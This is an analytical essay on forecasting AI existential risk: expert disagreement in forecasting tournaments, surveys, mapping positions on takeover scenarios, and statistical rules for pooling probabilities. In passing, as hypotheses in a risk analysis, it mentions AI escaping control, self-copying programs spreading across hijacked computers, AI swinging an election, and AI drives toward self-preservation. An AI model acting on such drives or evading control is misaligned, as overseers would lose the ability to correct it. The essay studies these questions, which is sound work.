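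Some algebra shows why it is hard to do better. Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the probabilities that groups A and B give to some event, and suppose B's estimate of the risk will be $y$ if the event happens and $n$ if it doesn't. B's present estimate should then be $c_B\,y + (1-c_B)\,n$, while A expects B's later estimate to average $c_A\,y + (1-c_A)\,n$. The difference between the two is

$(c_A - c_B)(y - n)$

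So A can expect to bring B's estimate closer to A's only if they disagree about whether the event will happen and B's estimate depends heavily on the answer. For the sceptics on the METR question, $y - n$ is about 0.9 percentage points. Even if the concerned group were certain that METR would make the finding, it could expect the sceptics' estimate to rise by no more than 0.9 points. Most of any convergence would have to come from the concerned group lowering its estimate.

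The two groups also found different questions informative. After the METR question, the most informative one for the concerned group was whether major powers would fight a war lasting at least a year, perhaps because such a war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics wanted to know whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist by 2100, and whether AI would deliberately swing a democratic election. Common topics of debate, such as AI's economic effects in the next few years, were not very informative to either group.

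For each group, the most informative question was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The concerned participants would follow alignment researchers (people who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and the sceptics would follow superforecasters. Neither group cared as much about whether the other side's experts changed their minds. Even if anonymous rounds hide who said what, they can't stop people from trusting their own community.

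### Why the gap persisted

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had failed to understand each other, and found moderate evidence against it. The participants worked hard and could summarise the opposing arguments well. However, one reader noted in a comment on the institute's summary that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out that group's first point, that survival "requires many things to go right".

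Differences over the longer term explained much more of the disagreement than differences over the next few years, which explained little. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of regulation, coordination or cost.

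The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or very low human wellbeing. This question covers milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the similar answers don't show that the groups disagree only about timing. A forecast for the year 3000 is also likely to be vaguer than one for 2100. Still, many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, so being a sceptic here did not mean thinking that AI is safe.

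The two groups made these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that long chains of reasoning could predict the future. The concerned group began with what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

People with different starting points can agree about every piece of evidence and still not converge. If both groups learn something that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, each should double its odds of catastrophe. The sceptics would go from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned from 25% to 40%, so the gap would grow from about 25 percentage points to 40. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people can't knowingly continue to disagree, but his proof assumes that they start with the same probabilities, which these two groups clearly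 didn't.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the tournament's results. People may look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they won't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This pattern fits the explanation, but it could also appear if those participants were right about a danger still decades away. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so the short-run results don't show which explanation is correct.

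In the comments on the summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more explanation than predicting more of the same. Another reader thought this was probably right, but replied that complicated arguments are generally unreliable, and that one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to be an exception. The reply has some force, because the superforecasters had less personal stake in the answer than people who had built careers on AI risk. But the superforecasters earned their records on questions where the past was usually a good guide, so a failure to persuade them should count only modestly against the concerned position.

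### An audience that did change its mind

A much shorter exchange had a larger effect on people who were new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

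About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 (61%) didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
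|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern is plausible, since someone who already knows an argument has less to learn from hearing it. It also fits the two longer projects, where most participants knew the subject well by the end. But only two of the ten self-described experts moved, so the table can't show that expertise makes people resistant to the case for concern. Respondents also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, and those who found the talk eye-opening may have rated it too low.

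The larger problem is that the audience was self-selected, and half of those present are missing from the results. Some respondents may have felt pressure to give a higher answer, even on an anonymous form. No comparison group heard a sceptic speak for the same length of time, and there was no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares and Kestin, who ran the event, also wrote the study. It shows that a sympathetic audience's estimates can move several points in an hour, but not that the new estimates are better. Average confidence also rose, but that does not guarantee accuracy when the main speaker argued for one side.

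### Using a disagreement that remains

The two longer projects produced little agreement, but they revealed much more about the disagreement than a survey could have. A survey would have reported 0.1% and 25% without the reasons. After eight weeks of argument, it was clear that the two sides expected similar AI abilities but disagreed about how soon AI would take control from humans, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Other specialists can work on each of these smaller questions.

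Karger thinks both groups' estimates could be too high or both too low, so the truth need not lie between them. He recommends working through a decision separately with each group's figure. If the choice is the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, as some of the results in Clancy's report on the value of science do, averaging the figures would hide the most important uncertainty. He also suggests asking the two sides about policies directly. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may both support making AI companies liable for the harm they cause, without first agreeing about extinction.

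## Checking whether the plausible positions are covered

The adversarial collaboration of 2023 clarified two positions on AI risk in great detail. But its organisers had chosen participants who held one or the other, so a third position was unlikely to come up. A survey of thousands can also miss a position. To find the missing positions, an analyst has to list positions and the arguments for them instead of counting people.

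### What a large sample can miss

If a share $p$ of the people on a sampling frame hold some position, a random sample of $n$ people includes none of them with probability

$(1-p)^n$

A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of missing a position that 1% of people hold. With 2,778 people, the size of the 2023 ESPAI survey, that chance is practically zero, and the chance of missing a position held by one person in a thousand is only about 6%. If its respondents were roughly a random sample of the authors on its list, ESPAI reached people with almost every position those authors hold. But it mainly asked for numbers, so it couldn't report most of those positions.

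A probability estimate doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Two researchers may both put the risk at 10%, one because AI systems might escape control, and the other because a government in full control of them might use them to kill its enemies. They would want quite different precautions. The survey's categories also limit what respondents can express. ESPAI's five outcomes left respondents no room to explain how any of them would come about. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in scientific research.

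Surveying more people from the same list won't reveal positions that nobody on the list holds. AI researchers take similar courses and read the same papers, so they tend to know the same arguments. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes an extreme case of this problem in ecology. If all the animals live in a single cave, an expedition finds either every species or none, and one that misses the cave can't predict what lives there. The London survey, for example, was available only in English and went to people who had published in English. It may have missed any position that people discuss mainly in Chinese, and inviting another 100,000 people who had published in English would not have changed that.

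### How to map the positions

A map of positions can be built in five steps:

1. Break the main question into sub-questions, such as whether people would notice a dangerous system in time.
2. Collect written reasons from people in different fields and countries, including people who reject the main question.
3. List the possible answers to each sub-question. Include answers that nobody gave, and "something else".
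4. Write out the combinations of answers, remove any that contradict themselves, and note who holds each of the others.
5. For each combination that nobody holds, look for someone who does, or ask a capable person to write the best case for it.

The second step is hard because people leave out parts of their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasons given for them, from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out value judgements and definitions most often, perhaps because these seemed too obvious to mention.

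The same study helps with choosing sub-questions. Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root. They found seven disagreements between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the range on AI risk. Only three are roots that need mapping: whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance. The other four disagreements would disappear if the two agreed on the first root.

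On existential risk alone, the researchers counted 38 causal mechanisms on one side of the debate and 32 on the other. Only 12 speakers gave the main pessimistic mechanism, a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans. But the podcast's host chose the guests, so this catalogue also has gaps.

For the third step, it helps to have categories that logically cover every case. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or no one. Every such event should fit somewhere in these five categories. The last would include deaths caused by competition among many AI systems that are each harmless on their own. However, someone could accept all five categories without thinking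 of that mechanism, so complete categories don't guarantee a complete list of positions.

Writing out the combinations can reveal a gap even in a careful taxonomy. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' published statements into three doctrines:

- **Dominance:** whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and be able to overpower everyone else.
- **Extinction:** superintelligence will be just as powerful, but humanity will lose control of it.
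- **Replacement:** AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the existing political and economic order.

The doctrines differ mainly on two sub-questions, whether AI will be powerful enough to overturn that order and whether people will control it. Of the four combinations of answers, the one without a doctrine is AI that never becomes overwhelmingly powerful but still escapes control, such as programs that copy themselves from one hijacked computer to another for years. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit neatly into one doctrine. Some who expect the first builder to dominate also see a significant chance of catastrophe, which is another reason to record answers to sub-questions instead of assigning each person to a camp.

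### Eight combinations and two experts

Baum and colleagues identified three questions on which Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel disagree. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations, and Bostrom and Goertzel hold only two of them.

Baum and colleagues also weighted each answer by how plausible they judged it to be, giving Goertzel's answers 90% and 70% on the first two questions and Bostrom's answer 90% on the third. Multiplying the weights, which treats the three questions as independent, gives a weight for every combination of answers.

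| Would people notice an AI's bad values in time? | How hard is it to give an AI good values? | Would an AI with bad values keep them? | Held by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | Very hard | Yes | Bostrom | 2.7% |
| Probably not | Very hard | Perhaps not | Neither | 0.3% |
| Probably not | Manageable | Yes | Neither | 6.3% |
| Probably not | Manageable | Perhaps not | Neither | 0.7% |
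| Probably | Very hard | Yes | Neither | 24.3% |
| Probably | Very hard | Perhaps not | Neither | 2.7% |
| Probably | Manageable | Yes | Neither | 56.7% |
| Probably | Manageable | Perhaps not | Goertzel | 6.3% |

Bostrom's and Goertzel's own positions together get only 9% of the weight. Baum and colleagues have low confidence in their weights, but even if every answer had a weight of 50%, three quarters of the total would fall on combinations that neither expert holds. An analyst who considered only the two experts' complete positions would leave out the combination that Baum and colleagues find most plausible.

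These mixed positions can also have different practical consequences. Someone who thinks it is very hard to give an AI good values, but that bad values would show early, has a strong reason to fund testing. Someone who thinks giving an AI good values is manageable, but that bad values would stay hidden, has more reason to work on getting the values right the first time.

The answers can also affect one another. The possibility that an AI's values will change is reassuring if the AI starts with bad values but, as Baum and colleagues point out, could be a danger if it starts with good ones. Checking coverage therefore requires considering each combination of answers as a whole.

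The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no question, so ten questions would have 1,024. It is best to keep only the sub-questions that would noticeably change the risk estimate, and to merge combinations that lead to the same forecast. Two answers per question may also be too few, since Bostrom and Goertzel could both be wrong about any of the three.

### Two clusters among 111 experts

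*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, is one of the few surveys to ask AI experts about the reasons for their views. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of views. People in the "controllable tool" cluster tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that developers can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tend to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

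The clusters come from correlations between pairs of statements, so they describe beliefs that tend to go together and don't divide the experts into two camps. Of the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

A larger survey also casts doubt on the idea of two camps. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and others sorted 2,352 AI scientists into five profiles. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits.

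Experts who were more familiar with ideas from AI safety tended to agree less with the "tool" statements. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the strongest correlation Field found between familiarity and any of the main beliefs was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

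The survey's best-known figure also overstates how unfamiliar experts are with these ideas. According to Field's summary, 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. In a small test of this, experts in the survey read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology and one was a neutral news article. The experts' views barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that people would become worried if they knew the arguments.

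The sample also limits what we can conclude. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey. Ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge. They knew the terms and were worried, so they alone could have produced part of the weak correlation.

The more serious limit on coverage is that Field took the nine statements from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. None of the statements is about people misusing AI, or about one country using it to dominate the rest, so no cluster could form around those views. Such views appeared when respondents could write freely. One complained that the debate is about rogue AI and not about "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", and another was more concerned about corporations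 using AI unethically.

### What researchers write in their own words

O'Donovan and colleagues relied much more on free text, sorting researchers' main worries about AI into 51 categories. The 3.4% who named existential risk are a share of people, whereas ESPAI's 5% median is a probability, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, the median estimate would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their main concern. A researcher who gave extinction a 1% chance might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

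The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided up the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding them to existential risk gives 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest category. The true total may be a little lower, because one answer could belong to several categories. On the other hand, an answer about terrorists using AI to design a virus would presumably have counted as malicious use.

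The open question was good at showing the range of concerns, from dull software to a new cold war. Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who didn't (5% compared with 1%). Part of the difference may therefore be about whether such AI will ever exist, which could be a sub-question on the map.

But a worry such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" isn't yet a position, because it names an outcome without explaining how it would happen or why people would fail to stop it. A follow-up question such as "How would that happen, and what would have to go wrong first?" would get closer to drawing out a position.

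### Estimating how much was missed

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a catalogue of observed types can look complete, so people easily assume that types they haven't seen don't exist. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and their methods give a rough estimate of how many positions a set of interviews has missed.

The simplest method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's code-breaking work in the Second World War. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recounts that Turing never published the theory but allowed Good to do so. In the form that Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give for species, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

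$\dfrac{f_1}{n}$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose that 100 experts each describe one position, and that 12 of the positions come from only one expert each. The next expert then has about a 12% chance of voicing a new one.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 100 experts at random. There is a 12% chance that none of the other 99 gave the same position as this person. A 101st expert should be about as likely to give a position that none of the first 100 gave.

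The positions that came up more than once help to predict what further interviews would find. Suppose that 6 positions came up twice, 3 came up three times and 2 came up four times, while two common positions had 29 and 30 supporters. That makes 25 positions from 100 experts. The Good–Toulmin estimator, which Eriksson recommends for samples up to about double the original size, predicts the number of new positions from another 100 experts by alternately adding and subtracting:

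$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots = 12 - 6 + 3 - 2 + 1 - 1 = 7$

A rough estimate of the total number of missing positions is $f_1^2 / (2f_2) = 144/12 = 12$. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimates like this tend to be too low when there are many rare types.

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody seems to have applied the method to experts' positions on superintelligence. But Kornish and Ulrich (2009), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied it to large samples of ideas for innovations. They estimated that about 1,000 distinct ideas existed in the narrowest of their subject areas, and more than 2,000 in the broader ones.

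The estimate depends on a few assumptions:

- **The sample is random.** An organiser who wants to find as many positions as possible will deliberately look for unusual people. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* compares random sampling with choosing each source for the new information it adds. Choosing sources this way makes sense when the aim is coverage, but the formula then no longer applies.
- **Each expert voices one position.** If experts can voice several, $f_1/n$ estimates the average number of new positions from the next expert, not the chance of getting at least one.
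- **The sorting is consistent.** Someone who treats every rewording as a new position will inflate $f_1$. Merging rare answers has the opposite effect. The smallest category in the London survey's published list had about four answers, so the formula would give almost no chance of a new category. That mainly reflects how broad the categories were.

Even under perfect conditions, the method estimates only what other people like the respondents would say, so it can't detect a position that nobody has conceived. The 12% is also not the probability that one of the missing positions is true, because the rare positions may all be wrong, or one of them may be right. Deciding how much probability to give to missing positions is a separate problem.

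### Keeping out poor arguments

Widening the list may give bad arguments influence just because they are on it. The workshop with one advocate for each of four positions had an average estimate of about 23%. If the organiser invites a fifth person, who puts the risk at 90% for no good reason, the average rises to 36%. Splitting one position into two versions can also raise the average. If the original workshop had two advocates of the 50% position instead of one, the average would rise from 23% to 28% without any new argument.

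There is also some reason to expect rare positions to be worse on average. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, the ideas least like any others were generally not the most valuable. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* argues that researchers who interview people may need only the most important ideas, and that the number of people who mention an idea is one guide to its importance. Relying on that guide is reasonable when studying what a community thinks, but riskier for superintelligence, where a good argument may be rare because it is new.

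The main answer to the worry is that a listed position can be given less weight than others, or none. Baum and colleagues saw no reason to believe that all AIs would come to share the same values, but they still gave this possibility a weight of 10% in their analysis. They also accepted that some arguments are so clearly flawed that they deserve no weight.

An analyst can use a few tests to decide which positions are plausible enough to keep:

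- Can its supporters explain what would happen, step by step, without a missing premise? "A superintelligence would be kind because it would be wise" depends on the unstated claim that wisdom always brings kindness.
- Is every step compatible with what people already know about AI, institutions and physics?
- Does it lead to a different estimate or a different precaution from the positions already listed? If not, it should be merged with one of them.
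- Can a well-informed critic say which premise is false? A critic who can only say that the conclusion sounds absurd hasn't refuted it.
- Would the same reasoning have predicted disasters, or safety, for earlier technologies where the opposite happened? This should lower confidence in the position, but it isn't decisive, because superintelligence may differ from those technologies in ways that matter.

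The tests don't include how many supporters a position has or how famous they are. Reassuring positions need to pass the same tests as alarming ones. Analysts may be strict only with views they dislike, so it helps to have people from opposing sides apply the tests separately. Analysts should also publish the rejected positions, with the reason for each rejection, so that readers who disagree can put them back.

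## Combining the probabilities with means, medians and odds

An analyst who has probabilities from experts representing every plausible position still has to combine them into one number. Doing this by a fixed rule is called pooling. The choice of rule matters most when the answers are far apart, as they are on superintelligence. For example, the same six answers can give 19.4% under one common rule and 1.0% under another.

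### Four ways to pool

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the probabilities that $n$ experts give to the same event, and let $o_1, \dots, o_n$ be those probabilities expressed as odds.

- The linear pool is a weighted mean of the probabilities, $p = w_1p_1 + \dots + w_np_n$, with weights that add up to 1. If every expert has the same weight, it is the ordinary mean.
- The median is the middle answer, or the mean of the middle two.
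- The geometric mean of odds is the $n$th root of the product of the odds, $o = (o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n)^{1/n}$, converted back to a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.
- Extremizing is an adjustment to an answer that has already been pooled. It multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor $d$ greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to the power $d$. With $d = 1.5$, a pooled 20% becomes 11% and a pooled 80% becomes 89%.

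### Five answers and a sixth

Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23.2% and the median is 5%. As odds, the estimates are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The geometric mean of these odds is the fifth root of their product (about 0.0000012), which is 0.065, or a probability of 6.1%.

The table shows the effect of adding a sixth expert who says 0.0001%, or one in a million, and of some other changes to the panel.

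| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five experts | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Without the expert at 90% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| With a sixth expert at 1% | 19.5% | 3% | 4.6% |
| With a sixth expert at 0.0001% | 19.4% | 3% | 1.0% |
| With a sixth expert at 0% | 19.4% | 3% | 0% |

The mean depends heavily on whether the panel includes the expert who said 90%, who accounts for 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. But the mean barely changes if the sixth expert says one in a million instead of 1%.

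The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low estimates. It falls by more than two thirds if the expert at 90% is left out, and by more than four fifths with the one-in-a-million answer. If the expert at 90% said 99.9999% instead, it would rise from 6.1% to 40%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only to 25.2%.

No single answer can move the median far in this example, but the median can also stay the same when an expert's view changes greatly. If the expert at 20% switched to 99%, two of the five would expect a catastrophe, and the median would still be 5%.

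The result from a small panel therefore depends heavily on who happens to be chosen. If 10% of a profession would answer one in a million, a random panel of six has a 53% chance of including none of them. With other answers like those above, the geometric mean would be about equally likely to be several percent or about 1%.

Larger panels reduce this problem. Multiplying one expert's odds by $k$ multiplies the pooled odds in a panel of $n$ by $k^{1/n}$. If one person changes their answer from 1% to one in a million, the pooled odds fall by a factor of 4.6 in a panel of six, but by only about 1.1 in a panel of 100. A large panel doesn't help if the question's format pushes many people towards tiny numbers, as the "1 in X" format may have done with the college graduates.

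### Why one zero is enough

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever everyone else said, because the method multiplies the odds together and 0% corresponds to odds of zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and pushes the result to 100%. If a panel contains both answers, the result is undefined.

This happens with data from the 2022 tournament, in which seven people gave exactly 0% for human extinction from AI by 2100. They were about 4% of those who answered, but taking their answers literally would make the pooled risk zero. One in twenty of the other participants put the risk at 37% or more.

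The small number used to replace the zeros matters less in a panel this large than in a small one. Using one in a billion instead of one in a million would lower the tournament's pooled odds by about a quarter. In a panel of five with one zero, the same change would divide the pooled odds by four.

Analysts can also limit extreme answers, which is called winsorizing. For example, they might change everything below 10% to 10% and everything above 90% to 90%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tried various limits on ESPAI's 2023 forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work. With limits of 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the ordinary mean.

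The five invented answers happen to behave in the same way. With those limits they become 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, and their geometric mean of odds is 23.9%, close to the original answers' mean of 23.2%. Using the mean is therefore a bit like refusing to believe anyone who says they are more than 90% sure. Adamczewski considers this extreme distrust for a survey that asked half of its respondents for the dates of a 10% and a 90% chance. But he doesn't recommend winsorizing for a headline figure either, because the choice of limits is subjective and greatly affects the result.

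### Merging outcomes

Surveys sometimes ask about several kinds of catastrophe separately. Ideally, the total probability would be the same whether the analyst adds up the probabilities of the different kinds before or after pooling the experts' estimates.

Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One assigns 9% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% for each outcome, so the total is still 10%.

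With more than two outcomes, the geometric method takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. With only two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. Here it gives 3% for extinction, 3% for disempowerment and 90% for neither. These add up to 96%, so after rescaling, the risk of catastrophe is (3 + 3) / 96 = 6.25%. Both experts said 10%, but the pooled risk is lower because they disagreed about which kind of catastrophe to expect.

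Leaving out the rescaling doesn't help, because the combined probabilities may then not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay in favour of the linear pool, gives an example with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. Rescaling raises each to a third, but then the combined probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

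Medians do even worse in this example, giving each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%. Murphy and colleagues reported means instead of medians for LEAP's questions about AI scenarios because means keep the total at 100%.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the theorem behind these examples. A rule is "eventwise independent" if the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give it. With more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and preserve any opinion that all the experts share. One practical benefit is that nobody can change the pooled probability of extinction by adding or removing other outcomes on the questionnaire.

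The theorem doesn't apply if the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The geometric mean of odds then avoids the problem, as long as nobody divides catastrophe into different kinds.

### Learning something new

The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by ten. Their estimates rise to 9.2% and 71.4%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 33.4%. Combining their original odds first and then multiplying by ten also gives 33.4%.

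| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.0% | 40.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 33.4% | 33.4% |

When new information changes every expert's odds by the same factor, the mean of their probabilities depends on whether the analyst pools them before or after updating on it. The geometric mean of odds gives the same result either way, a property called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List note that without this property, someone could manipulate the pooled opinion by choosing when to release information. The median also has this property on a yes-or-no question if the number of experts is odd, because the middle expert stays in the middle.

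It isn't obvious that a good rule should pass this test, though. The expert at 20% thought the evidence more likely to appear than the expert at 1% did, so its appearance is also a reason to trust the first expert more. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if catastrophe was coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The expert at 20% then gave it a 14% chance overall, and the expert at 1% gave it about 5.5%. If the analyst changes the weights from half each to 72% and 28%, in proportion to these figures, the mean of the updated estimates is 54.0%, the same as when pooling came first. The mean is therefore consistent only if the analyst adjusts the weights each time new evidence appears.

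With fixed weights and three or more outcomes, the only way to satisfy eventwise independence, respect for unanimous opinions and external Bayesianity together is to copy a single expert, which defeats the purpose of asking a panel. The first two requirements force the rule to be a linear pool, and a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives all the weight to one person.

### Risk per year and risk per century

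The rules can also give different results depending on whether they are applied to annual risks or to risks over a longer period. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1%, and both treat the years as independent. The mean annual risk is 5.05%, which implies a 99% risk over a century. But the experts' own risks for the century are almost 100% and 9.5%, and the mean of those is about 55%.

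If one of the two is right and the analyst can't tell which, 55% is the sensible figure. Surviving the first few decades would be strong evidence for the second expert, and pooling the annual risk leaves this out. More generally, the experts may all treat two events as independent while the pooled opinion doesn't. Dietrich and List report that linear and geometric pools both have this defect, unless one expert gets all the weight.

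An analyst should calculate the quantity of interest, such as the risk by 2100, separately for each expert, and only then combine the results.

### Shared evidence or separate evidence

On a yes-or-no question, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds always fall between the lowest and highest estimates. That makes sense if the experts have all seen the same evidence and only interpret it differently. If each has found something the others don't know, the right probability may lie outside that range.

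*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two answers of 25% can justify very different conclusions, depending on where the people started. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds separate evidence against a claim, and both move to 25%. Each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, so together they have 9 to 1, and the combined probability is 10%. If they had started at 10% and both moved up to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

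Extremizing is a compromise between averaging and adding up all the evidence. If $o_0$ is the odds the experts started from, and $\overline{\ln o}$ is the average of their log-odds, a more general version is

$\ln o = \ln o_0 + d\,(\overline{\ln o} - \ln o_0)$

Setting $d = 1$ gives the geometric mean of odds, while setting $d = n$ means treating every expert's evidence as completely separate. The usual version of extremizing assumes that everyone started from even odds.

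Extremizing is hard to apply to superintelligence because the result depends heavily on the starting point. Extremizing the five experts' 6.1% by a factor of 1.5 lowers it to 1.6% if the starting point was 50%, but raises it to 14% if the starting point was 1%. Nobody has a base rate for this kind of catastrophe, so nobody knows whether to raise or lower the estimate. Many of the experts have also read the same papers, which suggests that $d$ should be close to 1 anyway.

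### Arguments about extreme answers

Defenders of the geometric mean say that the ordinary mean discards information from confident people. For example, nine out of ten people might say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, while the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a very good buy. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million.

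But the same ten numbers could come from a question about whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people estimate how often such a sequence would occur by chance and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it is in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. This time the tenth person is right. Both examples come from readers' replies to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, and they show that you can't choose a rule from the numbers alone.

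Another reply describes a simulation that favours averaging log-odds. The simulated experts all watch the same stream of information, but each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later tend to know more and give more extreme forecasts, so it helps to give extreme forecasts more weight. The simulation could fairly describe a panel following an election. On superintelligence, however, there is little reason to think that people who answer 0.0001% or 99.9999% have seen more of the evidence.

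The best argument for the mean is that it gives exactly the right answer when one expert has the correct model and the analyst has no idea which. The mean also limits the damage from a bad source. One person on a panel of 100 can move it by at most one percentage point, but can move an average of log-odds by any amount.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to find the truth. They prefer geometric pooling when the experts' information is shared, and multiplying the probabilities and then rescaling when it is private. Their main reason is how each rule behaves when new evidence arrives, so the conclusion is less convincing if the analyst is willing to change the weights.

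### Tests on questions with known answers

Ville Satopää and colleagues published one of the main tests in 2014, using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median, and its extremized version did best. The best extremizing factor was uncertain, however, and *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of pooling methods, gives a range from 1.161 to 3.921. Applied to the five experts' answers, the lowest factor gives about 4% and the highest about 0.002%.

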